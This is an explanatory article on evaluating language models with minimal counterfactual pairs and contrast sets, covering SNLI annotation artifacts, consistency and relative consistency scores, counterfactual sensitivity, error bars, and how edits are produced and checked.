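# Consistency on minimal counterfactual pairs: what the scores measure and what they show about causal structure

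## What is a minimal counterfactual pair?

A minimal counterfactual pair consists of two inputs to a language model that differ by a small edit, which changes the correct answer. Researchers use such pairs to test whether a model responds to the part of an input that determines the answer or to something that tends to accompany it. The usual score, called consistency, is the share of pairs on which the model answers both inputs correctly.

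Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to make edits of this kind. One original item pairs the sentence "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" with a second sentence, "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". The second sentence follows from the first. A worker then changed only the word "woman" in the first sentence, replacing it with "person". The elderly person could be a man, so the correct answer changed from "this follows" to "can't tell".

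The task in this example is natural language inference (NLI). A system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled "neutral"). Much of the work on counterfactual pairs starts from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. This gave about 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs.

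The gold label is the answer counted as correct. For about a tenth of SNLI, including all the test items, Bowman and colleagues had four more workers judge each item. They added the original writer's label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label. About 2% of these items had no majority, and all five votes agreed on only 58%. A gold label is therefore a majority judgment by readers, and it also depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking. SNLI workers wrote every hypothesis as a description of the same photograph as the premise, which makes most such cases contradictions. A reader who doesn't know this could reasonably answer "neutral".

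### Why ordinary test accuracy can mislead

People who write thousands of hypotheses for pay develop habits, which leave patterns in the wording that happen to predict the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named these patterns annotation artifacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. In SNLI, "sleeping" is a strong sign of contradiction because it clashes with almost any activity in a caption. So is "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, and both appear in the worked example that the workers got with their instructions. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the SNLI training hypotheses, all labelled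 as contradictions.

A hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained without the premise, can measure how well these traces predict the label. NLI labels describe the relation between two sentences, so a system that reads only one of them should do little better than guessing. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.00% on the SNLI test set, where always choosing the most common label gets 34.28%. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67% with a much simpler classifier that uses only single words and adjacent word pairs. Later figures are lower: Román Jaimes reports 61.6%, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports 57.7%. All of these results are on SNLI, so the differences come from the classifiers and their training. Each number is best read as a lower bound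 on how accurately the label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

Full models read both sentences, so they may not take the shortcut even though it exists. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into items that their premise-blind classifier got right ("easy") and items it got wrong ("hard"). The best of the three full models they tried scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The hard score is still about twice what guessing would give, so the model was clearly using some information from the premise. But the wording of the hypothesis points to the wrong label on the hard items, and the twenty-point drop suggests that the model relied considerably on that wording.

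The 86.5% score could not have revealed the problem, because test items normally come from the same workers, with the same habits, as the training items, and a rule that exploits those habits works on both. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, describe the problem as systematic gaps. In SNLI, for example, "sleeping" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment items in either the training or the test set, so a model that treats them as proof of contradiction is rarely marked wrong for it. Collecting more data in the same way would reproduce the gap.

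Nothing is wrong with such a rule in the ordinary statistical framework, because any feature that predicts the label is worth using. Kaushik and colleagues therefore use a causal definition, under which a property of a text is *spurious* if changing it would not change the correct label. Its association with the label comes from some common cause, such as a worker's habits. A feature is *robust* if its relation to the label holds in data from other sources. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) expresses the distinction in a simple mathematical model, in which an input has robust and spurious coordinates and the ideal edit changes only the robust ones.

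Real words are harder to classify. Adding "not" to a sentence is one of the best ways to contradict someone, yet a course handout from Stanford (2020) counts negation as an artifact, because one could build a dataset in which negation appeared with the other labels and no human reader would be confused. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives a converse case. The word "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, so its weight varies with the kind of review, but it isn't spurious, because calling something boring bears directly on whether the review is negative.

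Counterfactual pairs are designed to expose shortcuts by changing what decides the label and keeping the rest. If the edit changes only the premise, a hypothesis-only classifier receives the same text twice and gives the same answer twice. Since the gold labels differ, it can't be right both times, so its consistency is zero whatever its test accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues' results on single items fit this reasoning. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 69.0% on original items. They then tested it on two rewrites of each item, which kept the hypothesis but changed the premise to fit each of the two other labels. The classifier must get both rewrites wrong when it got the original right, and exactly one right when it got the original wrong, which happened 31% of the time. Its predicted accuracy on the rewrites is therefore half of 31%, or 15.5%, and its measured accuracy was 15.4%.

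When the workers rewrote the hypothesis and kept the premise, the same classifier scored 53.2%, well above chance, presumably because the new hypotheses had giveaway wording of their own. A pair exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut is in the text that the edit leaves unchanged, so the choice of which sentence to edit matters a great deal.

### Other edits, and two overloaded words

Most tests that make small changes to a text measure something different from what counterfactual pairs measure. A label-preserving edit, such as a synonym or a change of layout, should leave the model's answer unchanged. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* calls this invariance, and uses the term sensitivity for cases where the answer should change. A model can easily have one without the other. For example, a model that answers "neutral" to everything is perfectly invariant but fails every counterfactual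 pair.

Adversarial examples are label-preserving edits that someone has searched for because they flip a model's answer, and the search usually targets one particular model. Gardner and colleagues call this "almost the methodological opposite" of what they do. Each of their contrast sets is a test item together with one or more edited versions, typically with changed labels, and the people who write the edits don't consult a model, so that the edits don't reflect one system's quirks. Usage of the term varies, though. *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (2024) also applies it to near-synonym substitutions, such as "dejected" for "unhappy" and "minor children" for "small children". A score on edits like these measures invariance and should be reported separately from consistency on label-changing pairs.

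"What if" questions are also called counterfactual. To answer "If gravity were half as strong, how high could a person jump?", a model has to suppose something false and reason from it, all within a single input that has a single right answer. Each member of a minimal pair is an ordinary question about an ordinary text, with nothing false to suppose. The model normally answers each one without seeing the other, so the contrast appears only when someone compares the two answers.

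The word has a still stricter meaning in the work of Judea Pearl, who gave causal inference much of its formal language. There, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen, if one thing had been different. Working this out requires a causal model of the situation. One infers the background conditions from the facts, changes the one variable, and derives the result with those conditions held fixed. An editor who swaps "woman" for "person" in a caption does none of this, because nobody has modelled how the caption came about or asked what else in it would have been different. Kaushik and colleagues say that they take inspiration from the philosophy of causality without using its mathematics. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* states that automated rewriting generally lacks this kind of formal analysis too, and warns that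 people told to rewrite NLI items without negation may introduce another shortcut, replacing one spurious pattern in the data with a new one.

"Consistency" also has several meanings. In research on paraphrase, it means that a model gives the same answer to differently worded versions of one question, even if that answer is always wrong. In causal inference, it is an axiom that links observed data to hypothetical outcomes. For example, if a patient took a drug, the outcome the doctor observes is the outcome the patient would have had under the drug. Below, consistency means that a model is right on every member of a pair or contrast set.

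### Minimal pairs before 2019

Gardner and colleagues trace minimal pairs to linguistics, citing work by Pike from 1946. In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat". If swapping the sound changes the word, speakers of the language must treat the two sounds as distinct. People still want to use pairs to infer from a small, controlled change which differences matter.

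AI researchers took up the idea with the Winograd schema challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed in 2011. In the best-known schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A program that always picks the trophy gets only one version right, so it would score 50% if each sentence earned a point and zero if it had to get both sentences right to earn one.

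After the 2018 findings about artifacts, researchers began to apply minimal pairs to existing datasets. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers revise film reviews and SNLI items, both to test models and to train them. A year later, Gardner and colleagues had experts write contrast sets for ten datasets, covering tasks from sentence parsing to questions about images. They also extended the pair to a set of any size and proposed scoring a model by whether it gets the whole set right.

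### Two meanings of "causal structure"

A high score on such a test is a good sign for a model. Some researchers go further and take it as evidence that the model has learned the causal structure of the task, a phrase that can mean two things.

Causal structure can refer to the task, meaning which properties of an input determine its correct label. In the wheelchair example, the premise's description of the elderly person as a woman is such a property, and the wheelchair isn't. This is a fact about sentences and the people who label them, independent of any language model. Causal structure can also refer to the model, meaning which of its internal states cause its output. In the example, the question is whether some state inside the network carries the information that the person is a woman, and whether altering that state would alter the answer. Two models could agree on every pair in a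 test and reach their answers through quite different internal processes.

The claim examined here comes from *DISCO*, in which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained models on label-changing edits written by a large language model and found that these models were about 10% more consistent on three sets of pairs. They wrote that this demonstrates that the training enables models to "more reliably learn causal representations". A model that relies heavily on spurious features should get one member of a pair wrong when those features stay the same, so a model that keeps getting both right probably isn't relying on them. This inference covers only the features that the edits happened to hold fixed. Gardner and colleagues had already warned that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A contrast set can show that a model goes wrong near a test item, but it can't establish that a model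 doesn't, because nobody can label every nearby input. Consistency is also calculated from a model's answers, so it doesn't directly measure the representations inside the model.

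## How are consistency and sensitivity calculated?

A model can answer both members of a counterfactual pair correctly, only the original, only the edited version, or neither. Only the first outcome counts towards consistency, so a pair with one right answer scores the same as a pair with none. Accuracy counts every right answer. The table shows three imaginary models that each get 140 of the 200 inputs in 100 pairs right.

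| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 49 | 40 |
| Only the original right | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Only the edited version right | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Consistency | 70% | 49% | 40% |

*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) defines the score for sets of any size as the number of sets with every member right, divided by the total number of sets. For pairs, Chen and colleagues call the same quantity counterfactual accuracy. Other tasks have similar scoring rules. *Back to Square One* (2021) scores the twin sentences of Winograd schemas together. Chen and colleagues also describe the grouped probe metric from *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) as related. That paper tests whether a model can answer questions that should require connecting two facts without making the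 connection. It shows the model two contexts, each missing one of the facts, and combines the two answers.

The consistency score can depend on whether the set includes the original example. Gardner and colleagues require a right answer on the original, but some authors use "contrast set" for the edited versions alone. Leaving the original out can raise the score but can't lower it. Tasks that give partial credit also need a cutoff for what counts as right, because a set is consistent only if every answer in it is right.

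Larger sets give lower consistency scores because a model must get every input in a set right. A model that gets each input right 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes 64% of pairs, 41% of sets of four and 33% of sets of five. Gardner and colleagues' consistency scores for film reviews and for BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages, therefore aren't comparable. Their film-review sets have one edited version each, while their BoolQ sets have almost five on average (339 edited questions in 70 sets).

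Assuming that errors are independent gives only a rough estimate of consistency, though. The BoolQ model was 71% accurate on the edited questions, getting about 98 wrong. If those errors were independent, the model would get every question right in a set of average size less than a fifth of the time. The reported consistency was 59%, so all the errors must have fallen within about 29 of the 70 sets.

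### What guessing earns

A model that guesses uniformly among the three NLI labels, separately for each input, gets both members of a pair right one time in nine, or 11.1%. With two possible labels, it gets both right one time in four. In general, the chance of guessing all m inputs in a set correctly is (1/k)^m, where k is the number of possible labels. For four NLI inputs, that is about 1.2%.

A guesser that ignores the text gains nothing by favouring some labels over others if the test is balanced. Suppose it picks entailment, neutral and contradiction with probabilities p, q and r. If the three possible pairings of different labels are equally common, its expected consistency is (pq + pr + qr)/3, which is highest, at 1/9, when all three probabilities are equal.

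Guessing can score higher on an unbalanced test. If every pair consists of one entailment and one contradiction, guessing at random between those two labels for each member scores 1/4. Even on a balanced three-way test, a guesser that sees both members together and knows that their labels differ can score 1/6 by picking two different labels at random.

A model with 60% accuracy would therefore easily exceed 11.1% consistency even if its errors had nothing to do with the pairing. Comparing a model's consistency with what was possible at its accuracy is more informative.

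### The limits that accuracy sets

Let n be the number of pairs, a the number of right answers out of 2n, and c the number of pairs with both answers right. The complete pairs account for 2c of the right answers. Each remaining right answer belongs to a split pair, one with a single right answer, so there are a − 2c split pairs. That leaves n − c − (a − 2c), or n − a + c, pairs with both answers wrong. Neither of these counts can be negative, so

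max(0, a − n) ≤ c ≤ a/2 (rounded down).

With 140 right answers in 100 pairs, consistency can range from 40% to 70%, and models A and C in the table are at the two ends of this range. The range is widest at 50% accuracy, where consistency can be anything from 0% to 50%. At 95% accuracy, it must be between 90% and 95%. A high consistency score on an easy test may therefore add almost no information beyond the accuracy.

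Model B shows what happens when errors fall at random. The chance that a given pair gets two of the a right answers is a/(2n) × (a − 1)/(2n − 1), so the expected number of complete pairs is

n · a(a − 1) / [2n(2n − 1)].

This is very close to n times the square of the accuracy. For 140 right answers in 100 pairs it comes to 48.9.

Readers can use these formulas to recover all the counts from two published percentages. For example, *Back to Square One* tested a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, on 136 pairs of the original Winograd schemas. The model scored 89.71% by sentence and 79.41% by pair, which correspond to 244 correct answers and 108 complete pairs. The lowest paired score possible with 244 correct answers is 244 − 136 = 108 complete pairs, so the 28 errors were in 28 different pairs.

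On Winogrande, a larger collection of similar sentences, the same model dropped from 71.49% to 58.45% over 284 pairs. Its errors clustered within pairs, even though this 13-point drop was larger than the 10-point drop on the original schemas. The model completed about 166 pairs, where random placement of its errors would give 145 and the minimum was 122. It got both sentences wrong in about 44 pairs. On the original schemas, the model made only 28 errors and they didn't cluster. It completed 108 pairs, close to the 109 expected from random placement.

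If a report gives accuracy separately for originals and edited versions, the ceiling is tighter, because consistency can't exceed the lower of the two. A model that gets 90% of the originals and 50% of the edited versions right has an average accuracy of 70%, but a consistency of at most 50%. For sets of b members, Johnson and Marasović give the limits as max(0, a − n(b − 1)) and a/b, rounded down. The range widens quickly as b increases. With 80% accuracy on 100 sets, the number of complete sets is between 60 and 80 for pairs, but between 20 and 80 for sets of four.

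### Relative consistency

Johnson and Marasović turn this comparison into a single score, which they call relative consistency. They imagine every way of distributing a right answers over the 2n inputs and treat all of them as equally likely. There are C(2n, a) such arrangements, where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. The number of arrangements with exactly c complete pairs is

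C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c).

The first factor counts the ways to choose the complete pairs. The second counts the ways to choose which of the other pairs get one right answer, and the power of two accounts for whether that answer is on the original or the edited version. Dividing the product by C(2n, a) gives the probability of c complete pairs. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities from the lowest possible c up to the model's own, which is the probability that an equally accurate model with randomly placed errors would be no more consistent than the model tested. The abstract of their paper instead describes it as the probability that such a model would be more consistent, but the equation and the reported figures follow the definition given here.

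Johnson and Marasović's main example has 100 pairs. One model gets 130 answers right and completes 45 pairs, and another gets 150 right and completes 55. The second model has higher accuracy and consistency, and they agree that it is the one to use. But if the correct answers were placed at random, the first model would complete about 42 pairs and the second about 56. The first is therefore a little more consistent than its accuracy predicts, and the second a little less. Their relative consistency is 93.0% and 37.1%, respectively. This difference matters when comparing training methods to see which makes a model more likely, at a given accuracy, to get both members of a pair right.

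The score differs between two models in Gardner and colleagues' results that have similar consistency. One is a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. It had to decide whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or a noun, as in "They demanded talks with great urgency" and "They demanded talks with local US commanders". The other is a version of RoBERTa that answered questions from ROPES, a dataset of questions that require applying a background passage to a new situation.

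| | Pairs | Accuracy | Consistency | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 150 | 55.3% | 17.3% | about 0% |
| ROPES model | 974 | 40.1% | 17.6% | 97.8% |

By the counting above, the parser split 76% of its pairs and the ROPES model 45%. The parser's figure fits Gardner and colleagues' explanation well. There are only two reasonable attachments, and for a given combination of verb, noun and preposition, the parser seems to choose the same one whatever comes afterwards. That choice is right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other. A very low relative consistency is a good sign of this kind of shortcut.

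The accuracy figures are approximate because Johnson and Marasović averaged the score on the edited items with the score on the whole original test set, assuming that the originals in the pairs were typical of that set. The parser's result is too extreme for the approximation to matter, but the 97.8% is less certain.

High values are harder to interpret, because the calculation assumes that all inputs are equally difficult. Johnson and Marasović say that this is known to be false and that their formula also ignores any other bias in the model or the data. Suppose that a model gets each input in half of the pairs right 90% of the time and each input in the other half right 50% of the time, with the two answers in a pair otherwise independent. Its accuracy is 70%, and it completes 53% of the pairs on average. With 100 pairs, a result of exactly 140 right answers and 53 complete pairs has a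 relative consistency of 98.5%, even though some pairs are simply easier for the model and it has no special tendency to get a pair right together. The members of a minimal pair share nearly all their words, so they are likely to be similarly difficult. If the edited versions are consistently harder than the originals, relative consistency is biased downward instead.

For this reason, Johnson and Marasović's interpretation of a third model's scores seems too generous. The model had 26.0% accuracy, 8.0% consistency and 95.2% relative consistency on MC-TACO, which asks about the typical duration, frequency and order of events. They suggest that it "generalized well within the few cases" it got right, but a small group of easy pairs would produce the same scores.

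Relative consistency also depends on the number of pairs tested, much as a p-value depends on sample size. If the two models in the main example had kept the same percentages over 1,000 pairs instead of 100, their scores would have changed from 93.0% to almost 100% and from 37.1% to about 2%. With enough pairs, any clustering of errors brings the score close to 100%. This happened with the results Dheeru Dua and colleagues published in 2021 for three training methods, tested on 844 pairs from ROPES. All three get a relative consistency of 100.0%, which Johnson and Marasović take to mean that the better methods raised accuracy and consistency without any loss.

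If correct answers were placed at random among the pairs, consistency would be about the square of the accuracy. Standard training produced 65.7% accuracy and 52.1% consistency, which is 8.9 points above that square. The most successful alternative produced 76.6% accuracy and 64.7% consistency, only 6.0 points above. Higher accuracy leaves less room for an excess, but the excess also fell as a fraction of its largest possible value, from 0.40 to 0.34. Consistency improved, but higher accuracy on single items accounts for all of the improvement. Reporting the observed and expected numbers of complete pairs next to relative consistency would show this.

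Relative consistency can change sharply on small tests. CondaQA contains questions about passages that include a negation, and each passage also has a version that changes what the negation applies to. In Johnson and Marasović's analysis, two models each answered both questions correctly in 42.86% of these pairs, with accuracies of 66.84% and 66.33%. Relative consistency was 17.10% for the first model and 30.43% for the second. Johnson and Marasović suggest that the second model may have unlearned a few single items without losing complete pairs. But the percentages match a test of 196 pairs, so the second model gave only two more wrong answers out of 392.

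CondaQA also shows that pooling different edits in one large set can be misleading. Besides the change of scope just described, each passage has a version with the negation removed and a paraphrase. For the first of those two models, relative consistency was 17.10% for the change of scope, 10.06% for the removal and 100.00% for the paraphrase, but 99.92% for the full four-member sets. Johnson and Marasović warn that a strong result on two members can raise the score for the whole set, and they recommend working with pairs.

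A simpler score avoids some of these problems. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) calls it DICE, short for domain-independent consistency evaluation, and uses it for models tested on texts unlike their training data. These models may fail for reasons unrelated to the edit, so DICE is calculated only on cases where the model answered both the unedited version and a further control version correctly. *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (2024) leaves out the control and divides the number of complete pairs by the number of originals answered correctly.

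In this simpler form, DICE can be compared with the model's accuracy on the edited versions, which it should equal if success on one member of a pair has no bearing on success on the other. Using Gardner and colleagues' figures, the parser's DICE score is 27%, compared with 46% accuracy on the edited sentences, and the ROPES model's is 37%, compared with 32.5%. This agrees with relative consistency and doesn't assume that originals and edited versions are equally hard. The drawback is that the denominator, the number of originals the model gets right, changes from model to model. A model that gets ten of a hundred originals right, and also gets the edited version right in nine of those ten pairs, has a DICE score of 90% and a consistency of 9%.

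### Counterfactual sensitivity

All the scores so far depend on whether answers are right. Chen and colleagues also measure how strongly a model's predictions respond to an edit. Call the label that the model predicts for the original "old" and the label that it predicts for the edited version "new". Their counterfactual sensitivity is

½ { [p(new, given edited) − p(new, given original)] + [p(old, given original) − p(old, given edited)] }.

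The first bracket is the rise in the probability of the new prediction, and the second is the fall in the probability of the old one. Suppose a model gives the original version probabilities of .60 for entailment, .30 for neutral and .10 for contradiction, and gives the edited version .10, .20 and .70. The prediction changes from entailment to contradiction. The probability of contradiction rises by .60 and that of entailment falls by .50, so the sensitivity is half of 1.10, or .55.

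The formula doesn't use the gold label. If the correct label for the edited version is neutral, the model has failed the pair, and its probability for neutral has fallen from .30 to .20, but its sensitivity is still 0.55. A model that made the same mistake on the same pair by moving from 98% entailment to 98% contradiction, with 1% on each of the other labels, would score 0.97. Sensitivity therefore depends on a model's confidence as well as its responsiveness, and making all of its probabilities more extreme can raise the score without changing any of its answers.

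Chen and colleagues do use an intended label when they filter machine-written edits. They score each edit by the increase in a second model's probability for that label, so an edit with the numbers above and neutral as its target would score −0.10.

If the predicted label doesn't change, old and new refer to the same label, so the two brackets cancel. The sensitivity is then exactly zero, however far the probabilities have moved. Suppose a model gives the original probabilities of .90 for entailment, .08 for neutral and .02 for contradiction, and gives the edited version .48, .47 and .05. The prediction is still entailment, so the sensitivity is zero, although the probability of entailment has almost halved. If one more percentage point moved from entailment to neutral, the prediction would change to neutral and the sensitivity would be 0.415.

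The formula can be rearranged as the average of two margins. The first is the old label's probability minus the new label's on the original input, and the second is the new label's probability minus the old label's on the edited input. In the example that gave 0.55, the margins are 0.50 and 0.60. Neither can be negative, because each subtracts another label's probability from that of the model's top choice, so the score runs from 0 to 1. It reaches 1 only when the model is completely certain of both predictions. With only two possible labels, the score equals the sum of the model's confidence in its two predictions, minus one.

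An average over many pairs combines how often the prediction changes with how confidently it changes. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the predictions changed with total confidence, or that all of them changed with margins of 0.5. Only consistency measures whether the model responded correctly to an edit, and the two scores can move in opposite directions. In Chen and colleagues' results, one training set lowered sensitivity and raised consistency on the same pairs.

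### Sampling error

A consistency score depends partly on which pairs are in the test, and a different sample of equally good pairs would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every result. When each item is marked right or wrong, the standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the score and n is the number of items, which for consistency is the number of pairs. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. The parser's consistency of 17.3% on 150 pairs has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the interval extends about six points each way.

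The simple standard error formula is unreliable for accuracy on the same pairs, because it treats the 300 answers as independent when the two in each pair are related. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for how scores within a group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was about three times the simple one. For the parser's accuracy it is smaller than the simple one, about 2.0 points instead of 2.9, because the parser so often gets exactly one of the two sentences in a pair right. Consistency gives each pair one score, so it doesn't need this correction unless several pairs share an original.

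The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this works for benchmarks with thousands of items but fails for those with fewer than a few hundred, including many contrast sets. In an extreme case, a model that completes all 50 pairs in a set gets a standard error of zero, as if its score were certain to be 100%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives an interval that reaches down to about 93%.

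Comparing two models on the same test requires a different calculation, because they tend to fail on the same items. Suppose one model completes 120 of 200 pairs and another completes 110. If the scores came from separate tests, the standard error of the five-point gap would be 4.9 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. On a shared test, McNemar's test uses only the items on which the models differ. If 12 pairs are completed only by the better model and 2 only by the other, the exact version of the test gives p = 0.013, so a gap this large would be rare between equally good models. If the numbers are 20 and 10, p is about 0.10. The two consistency scores are the same in both cases, so the test requires results for each pair.

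*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculates how many items such a comparison needs. An 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level requires about 7.85 times the variance of the difference between the models' scores on an item, divided by the square of the gap. That is about 210 and 460 pairs in the two cases above. Gardner and colleagues' tests have between 70 and 974 sets, so the smaller ones can't reliably detect a difference of five points.

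Small gaps are also a problem on much larger benchmarks. Kotawala compared five models on four tasks from a public leaderboard. None of the seven gaps of two points or less met the standard, while every gap above five points did. On a test of 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten did not meet the standard, and that number rose to six after he allowed for similarities among questions on the same subject.

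### Scoring sampled answers

A classifier gives the same answer every time, but a language model that writes out its answer usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it may answer the same question differently on another run. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. He finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when models are compared at ordinary settings. Averaging over repeated answers removes prediction noise. On a coding test of 164 problems, two models compared problem by problem typically had to differ by 8 points for the difference to count as significant. Averaging over repeated answers as well lowered this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

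Miller and Wang discuss single questions, but their reasoning extends to pairs. The model answers each member of a pair several times in separate runs, and the pair's score is the share of right answers on one member multiplied by the share on the other. If the model is right in four runs out of five on the original and three out of five on the edited version, the pair scores .8 × .6, or .48. This estimates the probability that the model would get both right if it answered each once more. Matching the runs in order, first with first and second with second, would give the same result on average but with more noise, because it uses only 5 of the 25 possible combinations. The shares have to be multiplied within each pair before averaging over pairs, because multiplying the two overall accuracies would lose the information about which items are paired. The standard error should then be calculated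 from the spread of the pair scores, with n as the number of pairs. As Miller points out for single questions, repeated answers to one item aren't independent draws and can't count as extra items.

When the model gives its label without reasoning first, its label probabilities can replace repeated runs. In the example from the previous part, the model gave entailment .60 on the original and contradiction .70 on the edited version. If both labels are correct, the pair scores .60 × .70, or .42. If the correct label for the edited version is neutral, which the model gave .20, the pair scores .60 × .20, or .12. Using only the most probable labels would give 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

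The choice between these rules can make a large difference to the result. If a model gives the right answer in 70% of runs on every input, its consistency is 49% when scored on single answers. Taking the majority of five answers to each input raises this to 70%, and with many more answers it approaches 100%. All three figures are legitimate, but they describe different ways of using the model, so a report of a language model's consistency should state how many answers were used per input and how they were combined.

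Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, has a similar effect. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so the imaginary model above would be right every time if its answer were a single word. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being measured and can increase the variation between questions. In his example, the model's chances of being right on a set of true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and setting the temperature to zero triples the variation between questions.

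Multiplying the two shares also assumes that the model gets each member of the pair in a separate prompt. If both are in one prompt, the first answer can influence the second. The score should then be the share of runs in which both answers are right, and it shouldn't be compared with a score from separate prompts.

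## Are the edits minimal and the labels right?

Interpreting consistency scores requires assuming that each edit changes the correct answer to the recorded one and changes little else. The accuracy of this assumption depends on who or what wrote the edits and who checked them.

### Crowd workers

Kaushik and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded the longest fifth of the film reviews in the IMDb collection and took 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. They asked two workers to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A revision took about five minutes and paid $0.65. The researchers then spent four weeks reading every revision and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision.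 For each of the other 2,440, the researchers picked one revision at random.

The SNLI items went through a stricter check. Workers wrote four new versions of each item, two with a new premise and two with a new hypothesis. Three other workers then judged whether the intended label of each version was right, and the researchers decided when the three disagreed. An item stayed in the dataset only if all four new versions passed, which removed about 9% of the data.

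### Experts

Gardner and colleagues advise against having crowd workers write the edits, because the people who built a dataset understand best what it is supposed to test. For most of their ten datasets, those people wrote the edits. They listed the phenomena that mattered for the task, drew items from the test set and altered them accordingly. Gardner and colleagues consider it acceptable to try a model on a handful of early edits to see which phenomena deserve the effort, but not to look at its answers while writing the rest.

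Most edits took between one and three minutes, so a thousand took roughly 17 to 50 hours. Parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes per sentence, because few sentences allow a prepositional phrase to move from a noun to a verb and the annotator had to redo the grammatical analysis afterwards. Film reviews took about seven minutes each, with three people spending about 70 hours in total on 588 reviews.

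### Language models

Chen and colleagues automated the work in DISCO, which edits only the premise. A parser cuts the premise into phrases, and the program replaces one phrase with a blank. It then prompts GPT-3 to fill the blank so that the hypothesis becomes true, false or merely possible, depending on the target label. In the wheelchair example, the program could blank out "An elderly woman" and prompt for a phrase that makes "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" merely possible. Which phrase decides the label isn't known in advance, so the program tries each one in turn and produces many edits that don't work.

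Next, rules discard text copied from the prompt, edits that use negation words as a shortcut, and edits that leave the premise and hypothesis with too many words in common. The second model, an NLI model with 1.3 billion parameters, then scores the remaining edits by how much they raise the probability it assigns to the target label. Only edits with a large rise are kept.

iFlip, which Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) introduced in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, gives the generating model several attempts. A classifier reads the first edit, and if it predicts the target label, the process stops. Otherwise the generator gets feedback and tries again. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that influenced it most, or a written critique. For SNLI premises, the best earlier method changed the classifier's prediction in 40% to 48% of cases,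 depending on the generator. With the best kind of feedback, iFlip managed 59% to 66%.

Wang and colleagues call an edit valid if the classifier's prediction changes. This suits their main purpose of explaining what a classifier responds to, but it doesn't establish that the correct answer has changed. If the classifier wrongly treats some word as a sign of contradiction, inserting that word produces a "valid" edit. Making repeated attempts against one classifier also resembles searching for adversarial examples. The three participants in the user study rated edits of ten news articles for completeness, satisfaction and feasibility, but not whether the new label was correct. On SNLI, classifiers trained with iFlip's premise edits scored between 27% and 33% on human-written premise edits, slightly below a classifier trained without iFlip's edits, as one would expect if many of the labels were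 wrong. Anyone who wants test pairs from iFlip would need people to label them.

### How many labels are wrong?

Chen and colleagues asked three crowd workers to label each item in a sample of edited items and took the majority answer. The workers saw only the edited version. The majority answer matched the intended label for 82.55% of the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues' dataset and 83.14% of the generated DISCO edits. The DISCO sample had 510 items, and both percentages match whole counts out of 510 (421 and 424). A difference of three items suggests that the generated edits are about as accurate as the human ones, at a much lower cost per edit, but it doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that they are more accurate.

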